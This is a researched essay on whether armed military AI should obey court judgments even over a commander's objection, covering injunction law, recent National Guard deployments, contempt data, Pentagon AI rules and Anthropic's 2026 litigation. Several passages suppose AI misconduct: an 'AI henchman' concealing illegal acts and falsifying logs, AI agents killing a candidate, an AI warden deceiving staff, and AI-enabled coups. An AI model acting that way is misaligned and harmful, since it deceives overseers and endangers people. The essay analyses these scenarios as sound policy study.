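# Should military AI treat court judgments as binding?

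## What would it mean for an armed AI system to be bound by a court?

An armed AI system is an artificial intelligence system that can apply force, or that directs people or machines that do. Examples include a drone that picks out and attacks targets and a program that plans the routes of armed patrols. Whether designers should build such systems to obey court judgments, even when a commander tells them to carry on, is a question partly of constitutional law and partly of engineering. Few people have written about it directly. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, published by Lawfare, comes closest. In it, a group of American legal scholars list open research problems about AI in the executive branch of the US government ("ExecAI"). It asks, "Can ExecAI be designed so that it will automatically comply with court orders?" It also asks how far militaries should build legal limits into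 their AI that commanders cannot easily override, and leaves both questions open.

### How a court order reaches soldiers

A judgment is a court's decision on what the parties before it must or must not do. Judges usually give their reasons in a written opinion, but the judgment is the part that the parties have to obey. An injunction is a court order that either forbids an act (a prohibitory injunction) or requires one (a mandatory injunction). In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order, a short-term injunction that may come within hours of the request. A stay suspends another order, usually while a higher court hears an appeal. Courts can enforce their orders through contempt, the power to punish or pressure people who disobey, typically with fines or jail.

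In the US federal courts, Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure determines whom an injunction binds. The rule, in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, requires the judge to state the order's terms specifically and describe in reasonable detail the acts it restrains or requires. The order binds the parties, their "officers, agents, servants, employees, and attorneys", and anyone else in "active concert or participation" with them, but only once they have actual notice of it.

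A judge can stop a military operation by naming only the officials at the top in an order. In September 2025 Breyer (2025), a federal trial judge in California, ruled on the troops that the Trump administration had sent to Los Angeles. His injunction rested on the Posse Comitatus Act, which keeps the military out of domestic law enforcement unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. It forbade Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and the Defense Department from "deploying, ordering, instructing, training, or using" the troops to execute the laws, including through "security patrols". Two months later Immergut (2025), in *Partial Final Judgment*, barred Hegseth, the Secretary of Homeland Security and their departments from carrying out the memoranda that sent National Guard troops to Oregon. The National Guard is a reserve force that normally answers to state governors, but the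 president can call it into federal service under certain conditions. Both judges left the President out of their injunctions because older Supreme Court cases cast doubt on a court's power to enjoin him in his official duties. Breyer stayed his injunction for ten days. Immergut stayed the part of hers that undid the call-up, but the ban on deployment took effect at once.

An order has to travel from the top official down the chain of command, the line of authority that runs from the head of government to the unit. Military lawyers do much of the relaying. In October 2010 Judge Virginia Phillips issued an injunction against "Don't Ask, Don't Tell", the law under which the US military discharged openly gay service members. emptywheel's *Judge Phillips DADT Order Is Not the Victory Being Claimed* (2010) reproduces the text, which covered the Secretary of Defense, his agents and all persons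 "under their direction or command". Garamone's *DOD abides by 'Don't Ask, Don't Tell' injunction* (2010) reports that two days after the injunction, the services' senior lawyers consulted the Pentagon's general counsel and sent word to their counterparts, and the services halted discharges.

Two days may be tolerable for discharge paperwork, but it is a long time when armed people are standing in a street. The Oregon case shows that the chain of command can lag even over a few hours. Immergut issued her first restraining order at 3:40 p.m. on October 4, 2025. *National Guard troops briefly deployed to Portland despite judge’s order* (Wilson and Brynelson, 2025) describes emails, revealed at the trial, showing that nine military police had reached a federal immigration building in Portland at 11:35 that morning, on a shift due to end at midnight. They did not leave when the order came. A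 government lawyer told the judge that as many as ten soldiers stayed until midnight, though his colleague had earlier said 2 a.m. *A federal judge is poised to rule* (Kravarik and Wolfe) reports his explanation that the direction to comply "went high up in the chain of command", with a four-star general involved, and that this took time.

Immergut was sceptical, and asked whether it did not seem odd that California troops had reached Oregon by the next day. Immergut's *Opinion and Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2025) recounts that she had already responded to the new deployments with a second restraining order on October 5. She left contempt for a possible later hearing. The trial did not settle whether the delay was ordinary military friction or foot-dragging. In either case, the court's order had no effect on the soldiers until people further up the chain of command acted on it.

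### Why an order does not bind a machine

If the nine military police had been machines, the restraining order would still have bound the Secretary of Defense, the officers below him and the technicians at the controls, but not the machines themselves. Rule 65(d)(2), headed "Persons Bound", covers a party's "agents", meaning people or organisations that act for the party. The software industry also uses "agent" for an AI system that pursues tasks on someone's behalf, but that usage has no legal effect here.

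O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues observe in *Law-Following AI* that legal commands are always ultimately directed at human beings. The law regulates corporations and states through the people who act for them, and an animal can do harm but cannot violate the law. They propose making capable AI agents "legal actors", which would have legal duties even if they had no rights. This stops short of legal personhood, but they concede that it would be a significant change.

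Even with a duty of that kind, penalties for contempt would not work on a machine, because it has no money or liberty to lose. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, similarly argue that AI agents that simply do what their principals intend (a principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts) lack by default the fear of imprisonment, concern for reputation and dread of litigation that help to keep human officials within the law. A judge can still punish the commander, and the better that threat works, the less the machine's own lack of fear matters.

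The system must also receive notice of the court's order. A soldier in Portland could have read about the restraining order on a phone, or heard of it from a protester across the street. A machine receives only the inputs that its designers connected and its operators choose to pass on. Even if the machine is built to obey courts, a commander who wants a patrol to continue can leave the order out of those inputs.

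The legal duty to obey a court stays with humans. An armed AI system can be "bound" by a court only in the sense that engineers built it to change its behaviour when a valid judgment requires it to, even if the commander objects.

### Law-following AI, and a narrower demand

The closest existing proposal is law-following AI, which means AI agents that are loyal to their principals only within the bounds of the law. Such an agent refuses illegal orders and does not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. O'Keefe and his co-authors, who use this name, contrast it with an "AI henchman", which is also loyal but commits crimes that benefit its principal and avoids those that would get its principal caught. Faced with an injunction, a henchman would presumably weigh the chance of a contempt finding against the value of finishing its task.

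Earlier scholars mostly imagined that programmers would have to hard-code legal rules one at a time. O'Keefe and colleagues quote two of them, Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that somebody must turn an injunction "written in legalese, into code the robot can understand". The newer proposal relies on language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, which can already read and reason about legal prose with some reliability. The proposal is broad but does not require perfect obedience to every statute. Its proponents give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs), and are unsure where the list should end.

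Requiring a military AI to obey judgments that a court has already issued asks much less of it than requiring it to follow the law in general. In Los Angeles, a law-following AI with orders to patrol would have had to decide whether patrolling counted as executing the laws under the Posse Comitatus Act. Breyer found that the earlier cases did "not provide clear answers" for a deployment of this kind. The AI would also have had to judge the government's claim that the President has an inherent constitutional power to use troops to protect federal property and personnel. Breyer rejected that claim after working through a 1952 Supreme Court decision against President Truman's seizure of steel mills and two nineteenth-century cases that the government cited. He needed a trial and 52 pages to reach his answer. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law-following AI should read statutes by their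 wording or by their purpose. They also suggest that it might base its view of legality on a prediction of what courts would do, which is unnecessary once a judge has ruled on the operation itself.

The system would still have to do some interpretation. It would have to establish that the ruling is genuine and still in effect, that it covers this unit, and that it forbids what the unit is doing now. The last part can be hard to establish under Breyer's injunction, which applies "unless and until" the government satisfies a valid exception to the Act and leaves troops free to protect federal property in ways the Act permits. A patrol that circles a federal courthouse might or might not be allowed. But this question concerns one document and one patrol, whereas general law-following would require the system to check every order against the whole body of law.

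Requiring a system to obey only issued judgments also protects less than requiring it to follow the law. Such a system would carry out a plainly illegal order until a court ruled on it, and would go on doing so indefinitely if nobody sued. The Lawfare agenda raises the concern that AI will let the executive act too fast for courts to step in, and obedience to judgments does not help when an operation is over before a judge hears of it. The two designs can also conflict. A law-following system that trusted its own legal reasoning might disobey a ruling because it concluded that the judge had misread the statute, while a system built to treat judgments as binding would comply even if the ruling was mistaken. People who distrust a machine's legal reasoning will tend to see that as an advantage of the narrower design.

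### Which systems could understand an order

The label "military AI" covers systems with very little in common. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that a criticism of one type often doesn't apply to another. They loosely sort these systems into decision support, autonomous weapons and swarms, logistics and mission support, and office work. For court orders, the useful distinction is between a weapon that selects targets, an agent that plans or directs operations, and an agent that runs logistics or communications.

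A weapon that selects targets has to recognise objects such as vehicles, soldiers or aircraft in its sensor feeds. Image-recognition models can do this, but a model that takes only images as input cannot read a judge's order, so the order could not affect it directly. A person or another system would have to turn the order into a signal that the weapon's software can process, such as a recall command or a boundary on its map. Any decision to obey the court would have to be made before that signal is sent.

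Of the three types, planning systems are the one for which the idea of obeying a court makes most sense. In decision support, as Wood and colleagues describe it, vendors already advertise language models for drafting briefings and reports. Palantir advertises a plain-language interface for MetaConstellation, its platform for combining data from satellites, radar and other sensors. These tools advise human officers and don't direct operations themselves. If an agent that did direct operations ran on a language model, it could take the text of an injunction as input and compare it with the patrol plan.

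A logistics or communications agent is a borderline case of an armed AI system. It applies no force, and it counts as armed only where it directs the people or machines that do, for example by scheduling which drones launch. It may handle written messages all day, so it may be the first machine in a unit to receive the text of a court judgment. But it may lack information about the purpose of a given flight. If it withheld charged batteries to stop an unlawful patrol, it might also ground drones carrying medical supplies.

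### A drone unit over a city

Imagine a federal unit of twenty armed drones that patrols an American city. The drones carry image-recognition software. A planning agent built on a language model assigns their routes, and another agent handles batteries and messages. One officer commands the unit. The state sues, and a judge issues a temporary restraining order that forbids the Secretary of Defense and his department from using the unit to patrol the city. The planning agent receives the text of the order. The commander has seen it too, so under Rule 65(d) it binds him, but he tells the agent to continue the patrols. He may think the order is a forgery, expect an appeals court to stay it by evening, be waiting for word from his superiors, or not care what the judge thinks.

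The planning agent's designers had to decide in advance what it would do at this moment. If they built it to obey the commander, the drones keep flying and the court deals with him afterwards. This keeps a single line of authority, but compliance then depends entirely on whether the threat of contempt persuades him to ground the drones. In Portland, soldiers stayed at their post for more than eight hours after the judge had ruled.

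If the agent was built to obey the court, it recalls the drones and assigns no new patrols while the order stands. Compliance, which took until midnight in Portland, might take minutes. But a machine has then overruled an officer because of a document, and anyone who could forge that document convincingly could ground the unit's drones.

The designers might also have built the agent to suspend the patrols and refer the conflict to a human. This favors the court while the question stays open, because the judge ordered the patrols to stop. If the judge had ordered the unit to do something, pausing would have been disobedient. The outcome also depends on whom the agent asks. If the commander's own superior answers, halting amounts to obeying the chain of command after a delay, and if the court answers, the judge decides. The designers would also need to define "halt", since a drone in the air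 has to go somewhere, and flying home, landing on the nearest roof and circling in place with the cameras on are very different ways to stop a patrol.

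## Why not leave obedience to the human chain of command?

When the officer in charge of the drones tells the planning agent to carry on, the simplest answer is to let the court deal with the officer. American courts have always worked through people, because they have no forces of their own. In *The Federalist 78*, one of a series of essays urging New York to ratify the US Constitution, Hamilton (1788) observed that the executive "holds the sword" and the legislature "commands the purse", while judges control neither and depend on the executive to carry out their judgments.

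Hamilton argued that judges could safely keep their posts for as long as they behaved well, because their branch was too weak to ever successfully attack the other two. But the same weakness means that a judge who rules against the executive needs the executive to carry out the ruling. An armed machine that responded directly to judgments would reduce that dependence, but it would also leave less reason to be confident that the courts could not attack the other branches.

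### What a judge can do to an official who disobeys

A judge's main tool for enforcing orders is contempt. *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (Parrillo 2018), a study of federal agencies that disobey courts, distinguishes civil from criminal contempt. In civil contempt, a judge can jail people or fine them repeatedly until they comply, or make them compensate the other side for its losses. In criminal contempt, the judge punishes past disobedience with a fixed fine or jail term.

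Criminal contempt is a weak threat against a senior official. *Remedies for a Constitutional Crisis* (Baude, Bray and Levy, 2026) explains that the judge usually refers the case to a federal prosecutor, who works for the same executive branch as the official. The judge may appoint a private lawyer instead where justice requires it, but that practice is controversial, and the president can pardon anyone the court convicts. The pardon power does not cover civil contempt, but Baude and colleagues warn that using it could start a fight between the branches that the higher courts eventually back away from, leaving the trial judge defeated.

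Courts also depend on the US Marshals Service to make arrests. The service is part of the Justice Department, and the president can appoint and dismiss its leaders. Parrillo thinks people make too much of this. A statute requires the marshals to carry out all federal court orders, they do so routinely, and the rank and file have legal protection against dismissal without cause. He found nothing on contempt cases since the Civil War to suggest that a president might call the marshals off. He expects a president would try it only over something of "peculiar and extreme importance to him".

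The deployment of armed forces in an American city could easily be that important to a president. If the marshals did stand aside, judges would have few other ways to enforce their rulings. Attorney General Edward Bates wrote in 1861 of an old right of courts to summon ordinary citizens, the posse comitatus, to enforce their judgments. Baude and colleagues doubt that courts could safely rely on this right today, and it is hard to see how a posse could stop a drone unit.

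### How often officials disobey

Published appeals decisions contain little about what happens when a federal agency ignores a judge, so Parrillo and his research team went to trial-court records. They searched a database of judicial opinions and found more than 650 in which a court had seriously considered contempt against a federal agency, nearly all from after 1945. They also searched docket sheets, which are courts' logs of the filings in each case, from about 1990 onwards, and found more than 1,400 suits in which someone had started contempt proceedings against an agency or official, or about one a week. Parrillo obtained unpublished orders and briefs for some fifty suits and interviewed about a dozen lawyers who bring or defend such cases.

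Courts found contempt in 67 of the suits from the first search and another 15 from the second, but punishment almost never followed. Judges tried thirteen times to fine an agency as an institution, and higher courts or other supervising bodies stopped them in all but three minor cases, where the fines were tiny and nobody appealed. Judges fined officials personally in nine cases, but only three of those involved a truly disobedient agency and a fine that stood, of between $2,000 and $6,500 in 2017 dollars. Judges jailed a federal official or credibly threatened to in only four cases, and no official stayed in custody for more than a few hours.

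The most dramatic of the four came in 1951, when the Secretary of Commerce used aggressive tactics to avoid complying with a judgment. An appeals court came within two days of jailing him. The Supreme Court then delayed the sanction with a series of stays, and the plaintiffs settled at a large discount. Justice Robert Jackson objected to his colleagues' leniency, warning that "the evil influence of such an example will be increased by delay," as quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

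Yet Parrillo also found that contempt works, within limits. Agencies that had delayed complying often did so quickly once someone merely asked for a contempt finding. He attributes this to shame. Federal officials are surrounded by people who believe that the government obeys courts, and the Justice Department lawyers who represent them have reputations to protect before the same judges. The effect depends on disobedience being rare, which may be one reason judges hold back from punishing it publicly. It also depends on officials of both parties seeing contempt as a disgrace, and Parrillo worried that partisan polarisation could end that.

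Disobedience looks less rare now than when he wrote. *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026) reports an Associated Press (AP) review of court records from the first 15 months of President Trump's second term. Trial judges ruled that the administration was violating an order in at least 31 lawsuits, about one in eight of the lawsuits in which courts had at least temporarily blocked its actions. Judges had also recently pointed to more than 250 instances of noncompliance in individual immigration petitions, including failing to return property and keeping people locked up past their court-ordered release dates. Legal scholars and former judges told the AP that they could recall at most a few violations over the full terms of other recent administrations, including Trump's first.

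An earlier Washington Post tally, which Baude and colleagues cite, found that the administration had been accused of defying or frustrating court oversight in 57 of 165 lawsuits it had lost by July 2025. The Associated Press found a lower proportion, but its figure is more reliable because it rests on judges' rulings rather than accusations.

In 15 of the 31 lawsuits, a higher court allowed the underlying policy, limited the trial judge's efforts to correct or punish the noncompliance, or did both. Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, defended the administration, telling the Associated Press that officials are "generally complying, appealing and winning". He argued that many of the judges who found violations had ignored laws that plainly barred their rulings.

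The answer is only partly convincing. A party that thinks an injunction is wrong normally has to obey it until a higher court suspends or reverses it, so a party that disobeys and later wins has still disobeyed the order. But 15 out of 31 is a lot. A machine that enforced every trial judge's order at once would sometimes enforce one that higher courts would go on to suspend or reverse.

The administration also still insists that it obeys the courts. Baude and colleagues call its claim of perfect compliance an apparent "gross overstatement", but they take the claim as evidence that open defiance is still considered improper. They cite the case of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom the government wrongly deported to El Salvador. Senior officials repeatedly said he would not return, but the government brought him back in June 2025, though to face criminal charges. Thanawala reports that officials eventually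 backed down in about a third of the 31 lawsuits.

Much of the disobedience is evasion. In one case, Judge William Smith blocked the Department of Homeland Security from making disaster funding depend on states' cooperation with immigration policy. The department kept the condition on some grants but wrote that it would apply only if a higher court overturned his injunction. Smith called the move "ham-handed". In other cases, government lawyers argued over the meaning of words or said the government's conduct fell outside the order. A machine that stopped only when a commander said outright that he was ignoring a judge would miss this kind of conduct.

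### From civilian agencies to armed units

These figures come almost entirely from civilian government, and some of them don't apply well to the military. Parrillo found that compliance problems were most common when a court had ordered an agency to do something, such as write a safety regulation. The agency may lack the staff, money or scientific information to act in time. A military unit ordered to stop patrolling a city doesn't need comparable resources to comply, so it would have fewer honest excuses for continuing.

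Deportation cases are closer to military operations, because armed officers hold people by force and fly them away. In litigation over the Alien Enemies Act, an old wartime statute that the administration used to deport people, a court ordered officials not to deport or deplane the plaintiffs while it held an emergency hearing. One appeals judge later thought the order was too ambiguous for officials to have violated it, while another thought it was perfectly clear. The order had to reach people within hours, in the middle of an operation, roughly as an order to a drone unit on patrol would.

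Military discipline could make compliance better than in a civilian department, because soldiers are used to acting on instructions from above. Once the Pentagon's lawyers passed on the "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" injunction in 2010, discharges stopped across all the services. President Truman also obeyed the Supreme Court when it ruled in 1952, during the Korean War, that he could not seize the steel mills, although he privately denounced the ruling.

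Other wartime history is less comforting. During the Civil War, President Lincoln and his attorney general claimed a right to refuse court orders that conflicted with the president's view of the law. In 1861 Lincoln's officials refused to cooperate when Chief Justice Roger Taney tried to review a man's detention, although one scholar argues that this did not amount to defying an order. Parrillo reports that the literature contains no example of open presidential defiance since 1865, but he recounts two occasions when it came close, including a military trial of Nazi saboteurs in the Second World War. The attorney general told two justices he was "apprehensive" that President Roosevelt would execute the men whatever the Supreme Court did. The court let the trial go on, so Roosevelt never had to decide whether to obey a ruling against it.

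This is too little evidence to estimate a rate of military disobedience. It suggests that disobedience is most likely when a president thinks national security is at stake, which is when armed AI would be in use. Delay also does more harm in these cases, because a shooting can't be undone the way a withheld grant can be paid six months late.

### Subordinates who might refuse

In each of these episodes, the government needed people to draft the memo, fly the aircraft or guard the door, and any of them could have refused. O'Keefe and colleagues regard this possibility of refusal as one of the main safeguards against tyranny. An elected leader who wanted to become a dictator would need the cooperation of soldiers, police and civil servants, some of whom would refuse. If AI agents loyal only to the leader replaced them, the leader would no longer have to persuade anyone.

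Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, argues that a coup today requires the cooperation of human soldiers. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Automating only part of an army could remove this check, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep everyone else from intervening. In one of the report's scenarios, a government under pressure from a rival power buys robots to replace soldiers. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which should come first when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders.

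A rule that a court judgment outranks a commander's instruction would close part of that gap, but only once a judge had ruled. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate their argument with a story in which a court could not have helped. In 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A human team might have refused or talked to a journalist, but the AI team does neither, and no judge hears of the plan until the candidate is dead. The story supports building AI that refuses illegal orders in general, but not the narrower proposal that AI obey court judgments. That proposal would help more against a slow abuse, such as a deployment that lasts for weeks while lawyers argue about it.

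O'Keefe and colleagues also explain why an injunction against the human in charge might not be enough. A court can order an official to stop an AI agent from breaking the law, but if the agent is an AI henchman, the order only increases the penalty for being caught. The agent will still act illegally for the official's benefit whenever it can do so without exposing him to contempt. It might even hide its actions from him so that he can truthfully deny knowing about them. In the drone unit, such an agent could keep the banned patrols going and log them as battery tests.

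This argument applies to an agent with enough freedom and cunning to pursue its commander's wishes in ways he did not spell out. It is much weaker for a machine that only does as it is told. If the commander of an obedient machine decides to comply with the court, he tells it to stop and it stops, possibly faster than soldiers would. Problems then arise only if the commander decides not to comply or the court's order takes hours to reach him. The strength of the case for building in obedience to courts therefore depends a good deal on which kind of machine the military buys.

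The case for relying on humans also depends on how often they refuse illegal orders. Forethought describes human reluctance to follow such orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. In recent, more routine American cases, that check has been weaker. Nine military police stayed at their post in Portland for hours after a judge had barred the deployment, and human jailers have held people past their court-ordered release dates. Officials may go along with a late release but refuse to shoot protesters. This is hard to measure, because a leader who expects a refusal may never give the order. But the less often people refuse in practice, the less is lost by replacing them, and the more a machine that reliably obeyed courts would improve on them.

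### The case for a single master

One argument for leaving obedience to the chain of command is that the court's order already binds the commander, who, unlike the machine, has a career, savings and liberty to lose. If the patrols continue, the judge can call him as a witness and ask when he learned of the order and what he did next. On this view the drones are equipment, like a truck, and the duty to obey falls on the person known to be in control of them.

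If a military AI must obey courts as well as its commander, it is harder to identify who is responsible for its actions, because each person involved can blame someone else. Suppose the drones keep flying after the restraining order. The commander can say he knew the planning agent would stop if the order covered his unit, so when it carried on, he assumed his unit was not covered. Now suppose the agent misreads an order and grounds the drones while one of them is guiding an ambulance through a riot, and the patient dies. The commander did not order the grounding and could not cancel it. The programmers built what the contract specified, the Defense Department approved the contract, and the judge is generally immune from lawsuits over judicial acts.

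A unit is also hard to plan around if its machines might stop at any moment. Other units position themselves according to what its commander says it will do, and he can't do that part of his job if he can no longer promise that the drones will be overhead at noon.

Forethought notes that human operators are currently responsible for keeping military AI within the law, while the systems only follow instructions. It favours autonomous systems that would sometimes refuse orders, but concedes that people may be reluctant to trust a machine to overrule a leader who insists that an order is legal. A leader might also use AI to construct justifications good enough to fool the machine. Obeying issued judgments requires less trust, since a judge has already decided the legal question, but the system would still have to answer to both its commanders and the courts.

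The commander's legal duty would not shrink, though. Rule 65(d) makes no exception for a person whose equipment failed to stop him, and a judge could refuse to accept the machine's continued flight as an excuse. But the facts would be less clear. Responsibility can also disappear without a second master. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an AI prison warden that tricks the prison's medical staff into withholding a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. If a human warden had done this, the prisoner could have sued him under a federal civil rights statute. But that statute applies only to a "person", the staff acted in good faith, and in their example the state is immune, so the prisoner has nobody to sue. A unit with a named human commander avoids that outcome, which is a good reason to keep one whether or not the machine also responds to courts.

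Parrillo's findings are harder to reconcile with the single-master view. In practice, a judge may criticise a commander who disobeys a court but will almost certainly not punish him. Even the criticism comes after the event, as it would have in Portland. Shame is often enough to make officials comply if they accept that courts should be obeyed. Courts have little else with which to hold to account an official who does not accept this, or whose superiors praise him for holding out.

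Leaving compliance to people also lets courts and the executive compromise. Judges who order an agency to act often grant repeated extensions. Baude and colleagues describe how a judge who fears resistance may deliberately word an order loosely, so that the executive can fall short at the margins without a direct collision. They read the Supreme Court's approach to Abrego Garcia this way, since it required the government to "facilitate" his release, a word that leaves plenty of latitude. Officials and judges can work out between them what such a word will mean, but a planning agent has to turn it into a flight plan at once. If the agent picks the strictest reading, it may force the confrontation that the judge was trying to avoid. This matters less for a plain ban on patrols than for an order that requires the military to do something.

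Finally, the executive would own the AI, so a president determined to ignore the courts could have the feature that makes it obey them removed before giving an order that would trigger it. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could strip out many of the safeguards it recommends on the way to seizing power. But it argues that no leader can unilaterally remove some of them, such as technically enforced terms of service and government oversight, and that a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never try.

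For a drone unit, the value of a feature that makes the AI obey court judgments would depend on who could switch it off and who would notice. If one official could do it overnight in a routine software update, the court would be relying on the executive's good faith, as it does now, but would be less likely to find out if its judgment was ignored. If the change needed several people and left a record, the president would again have to find subordinates willing to go along, and a judge could question them.

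## What do today's military rules, contracts and AI company policies require?

The main American rules on military AI do not appear to require that it obey court judgments, so an official could apparently remove a feature that made a unit's AI do so without breaking them. The rules place duties on commanders, reviewers and suppliers, but leave open what a machine should do with a court order. Suppliers also set their own limits. In 2026 one of them, the AI company Anthropic, fought the Defense Department in two federal courts over limits on its model. Neither lawsuit concerned obedience to judgments, but both bear on who may build a refusal into a military AI.

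### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on weapons that act with some independence is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. In its summary of the main requirements, the Department of War (as the Defense Department has called itself since September 2025) says designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise or operate the weapons must follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement (a force's instructions on when it may fire). That list does not include court orders, but a commander with notice of one must still obey it under Rule 65(d).

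Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. But even a precise standard of human judgment would not help a court much. The directive guards against machines that use force without enough human control. In the drone unit, the officer is fully in control, and the patrols continue because he judges that they should. He might even cite the directive against an agent that recalled the drones over his objection, though his argument would be weak because the requirement concerns judgment over the use of force and a recall uses none.

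The directive also requires senior officials to review proposed weapons and, according to the Arms Control Association, sets out the criteria a weapon must meet. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that high-level officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Reviewers look at a weapon before a unit receives it, so they cannot consider judgments issued after their review, but they could ask whether the weapon has any means of receiving them. There may be little time for extra questions about some weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum that Hegseth signed in September 2026 to speed up the fielding of counter-drone systems. The memorandum calls for lawyers to finish their reviews of such weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need.

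The 2023 revision incorporated the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which include an ability "to detect and avoid unintended consequences". Drones flying a patrol that a judge has forbidden are still going where the commander sent them, so the patrol is not an unintended consequence. Engineers who work from this principle will build checks for malfunctions, and those checks would not flag the patrol.

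DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, which the Pentagon governs through other policies. The directive might therefore not cover agents like the ones in O'Keefe and colleagues' story that killed a candidate by hacking his campaign bus.

### The president's 2026 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the 2023 text. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* dates the memorandum to June 6, so the update was due by early September 2026. President Trump wanted the update to ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

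That instruction seems to favour the commander over the judge. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective", which includes no judges. But designers could rely on the word "lawful". If a judge has barred the patrols, it is hard to call them a lawful objective for the officials the order binds, so a system that grounded the drones would arguably still respect the chain of command. This argument assumes that a judgment settles what is lawful, which presidents have sometimes disputed.

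The memorandum also requires AI systems to comply with applicable law and to be "controllable", meaning that someone, whom it does not specify, can monitor them and take corrective action. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for respecting civil liberties and privacy law. Lawsuits come up only in a closing clause, which prevents anyone from suing the government under the memorandum. A resident who objected to the drone patrols would have to sue under another law, as California did with the Posse Comitatus Act.

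A separate provision of the memorandum requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without federal knowledge and approval. This rules out having the manufacturer receive each court judgment and send the drones a stop signal, which would be a simple way to make them obey courts. The wording leaves more room for a feature that the government itself runs, since a court is neither a company nor an adversary.

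Military planners also expect people to play a smaller part in starting operations. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the Pentagon approved new targeting guidance in April 2026 without publishing it. The guidance envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and warns that future wars may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, so this describes a possible future rather than present practice. If AI did start actions, an officer could no longer obey an injunction just by withholding the next command, and would have to step in and stop the machine.

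### Who decides what is lawful?

Hegseth had already changed the terms on which the Pentagon buys AI. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes three memoranda the department issued on January 9, 2026. One of them, an AI strategy, required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. A supplier that accepts this term cannot forbid any use the law allows. Defense One (2026) took this to mean that AI has to meet only the legal standard the department applies to force in general, not a higher one.

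The phrase makes the law the limit but leaves open who applies it. The department's own lawyers will usually decide first, because they advise on operations before outsiders hear of them. The supplier may read the law differently, but it may not know how the military is using its product. A court rules only if somebody sues, and until it does, a "lawful" use is in practice one the department considers lawful. In Los Angeles, that would have included the security patrols that Breyer later prohibited.

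"Any lawful use" is easier to apply once a judge has ruled. An injunction against the patrols makes them unlawful for the officials it binds, so an AI system that stopped helping with them would still do everything the contract promised. Even if the government expects to win on appeal, its officials have to obey in the meantime, and it is hard to see why a contract for lawful uses would entitle them to a machine that does not. The phrase therefore allows for a system that obeys judgments but does not require one.

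### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic objected to the new term because it wanted limits stricter than the law. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a federal trial court, set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024, and Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses".

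Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The company also believed that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Both uses might be legal, so an AI that obeyed issued court judgments would limit the military much less than these bans do.

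On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth warned that he would otherwise designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of sensitive systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation, barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, and accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

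Hegseth formalised the designation on March 3 under two different statutes. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, one in Lin's court and one in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that Lin sided with the company on March 26, issuing a preliminary injunction that blocked the government's actions while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the other statute. Its judges weighed a fairly contained financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during an active military conflict. Judges this reluctant to interfere with a software purchase might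 hesitate even more to issue an order that would ground armed machines within minutes.

Lin issued her final ruling on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process and had misused the first statute. She made the injunction permanent but left the Pentagon free to end its contracts lawfully and choose another supplier. She refused the government's request to suspend the injunction for seven days, noting that the government had been complying with her preliminary injunction for more than five months. This is useful evidence that the Pentagon obeys court orders, although following an order about a software supplier is a much smaller sacrifice for a military than calling off an operation.

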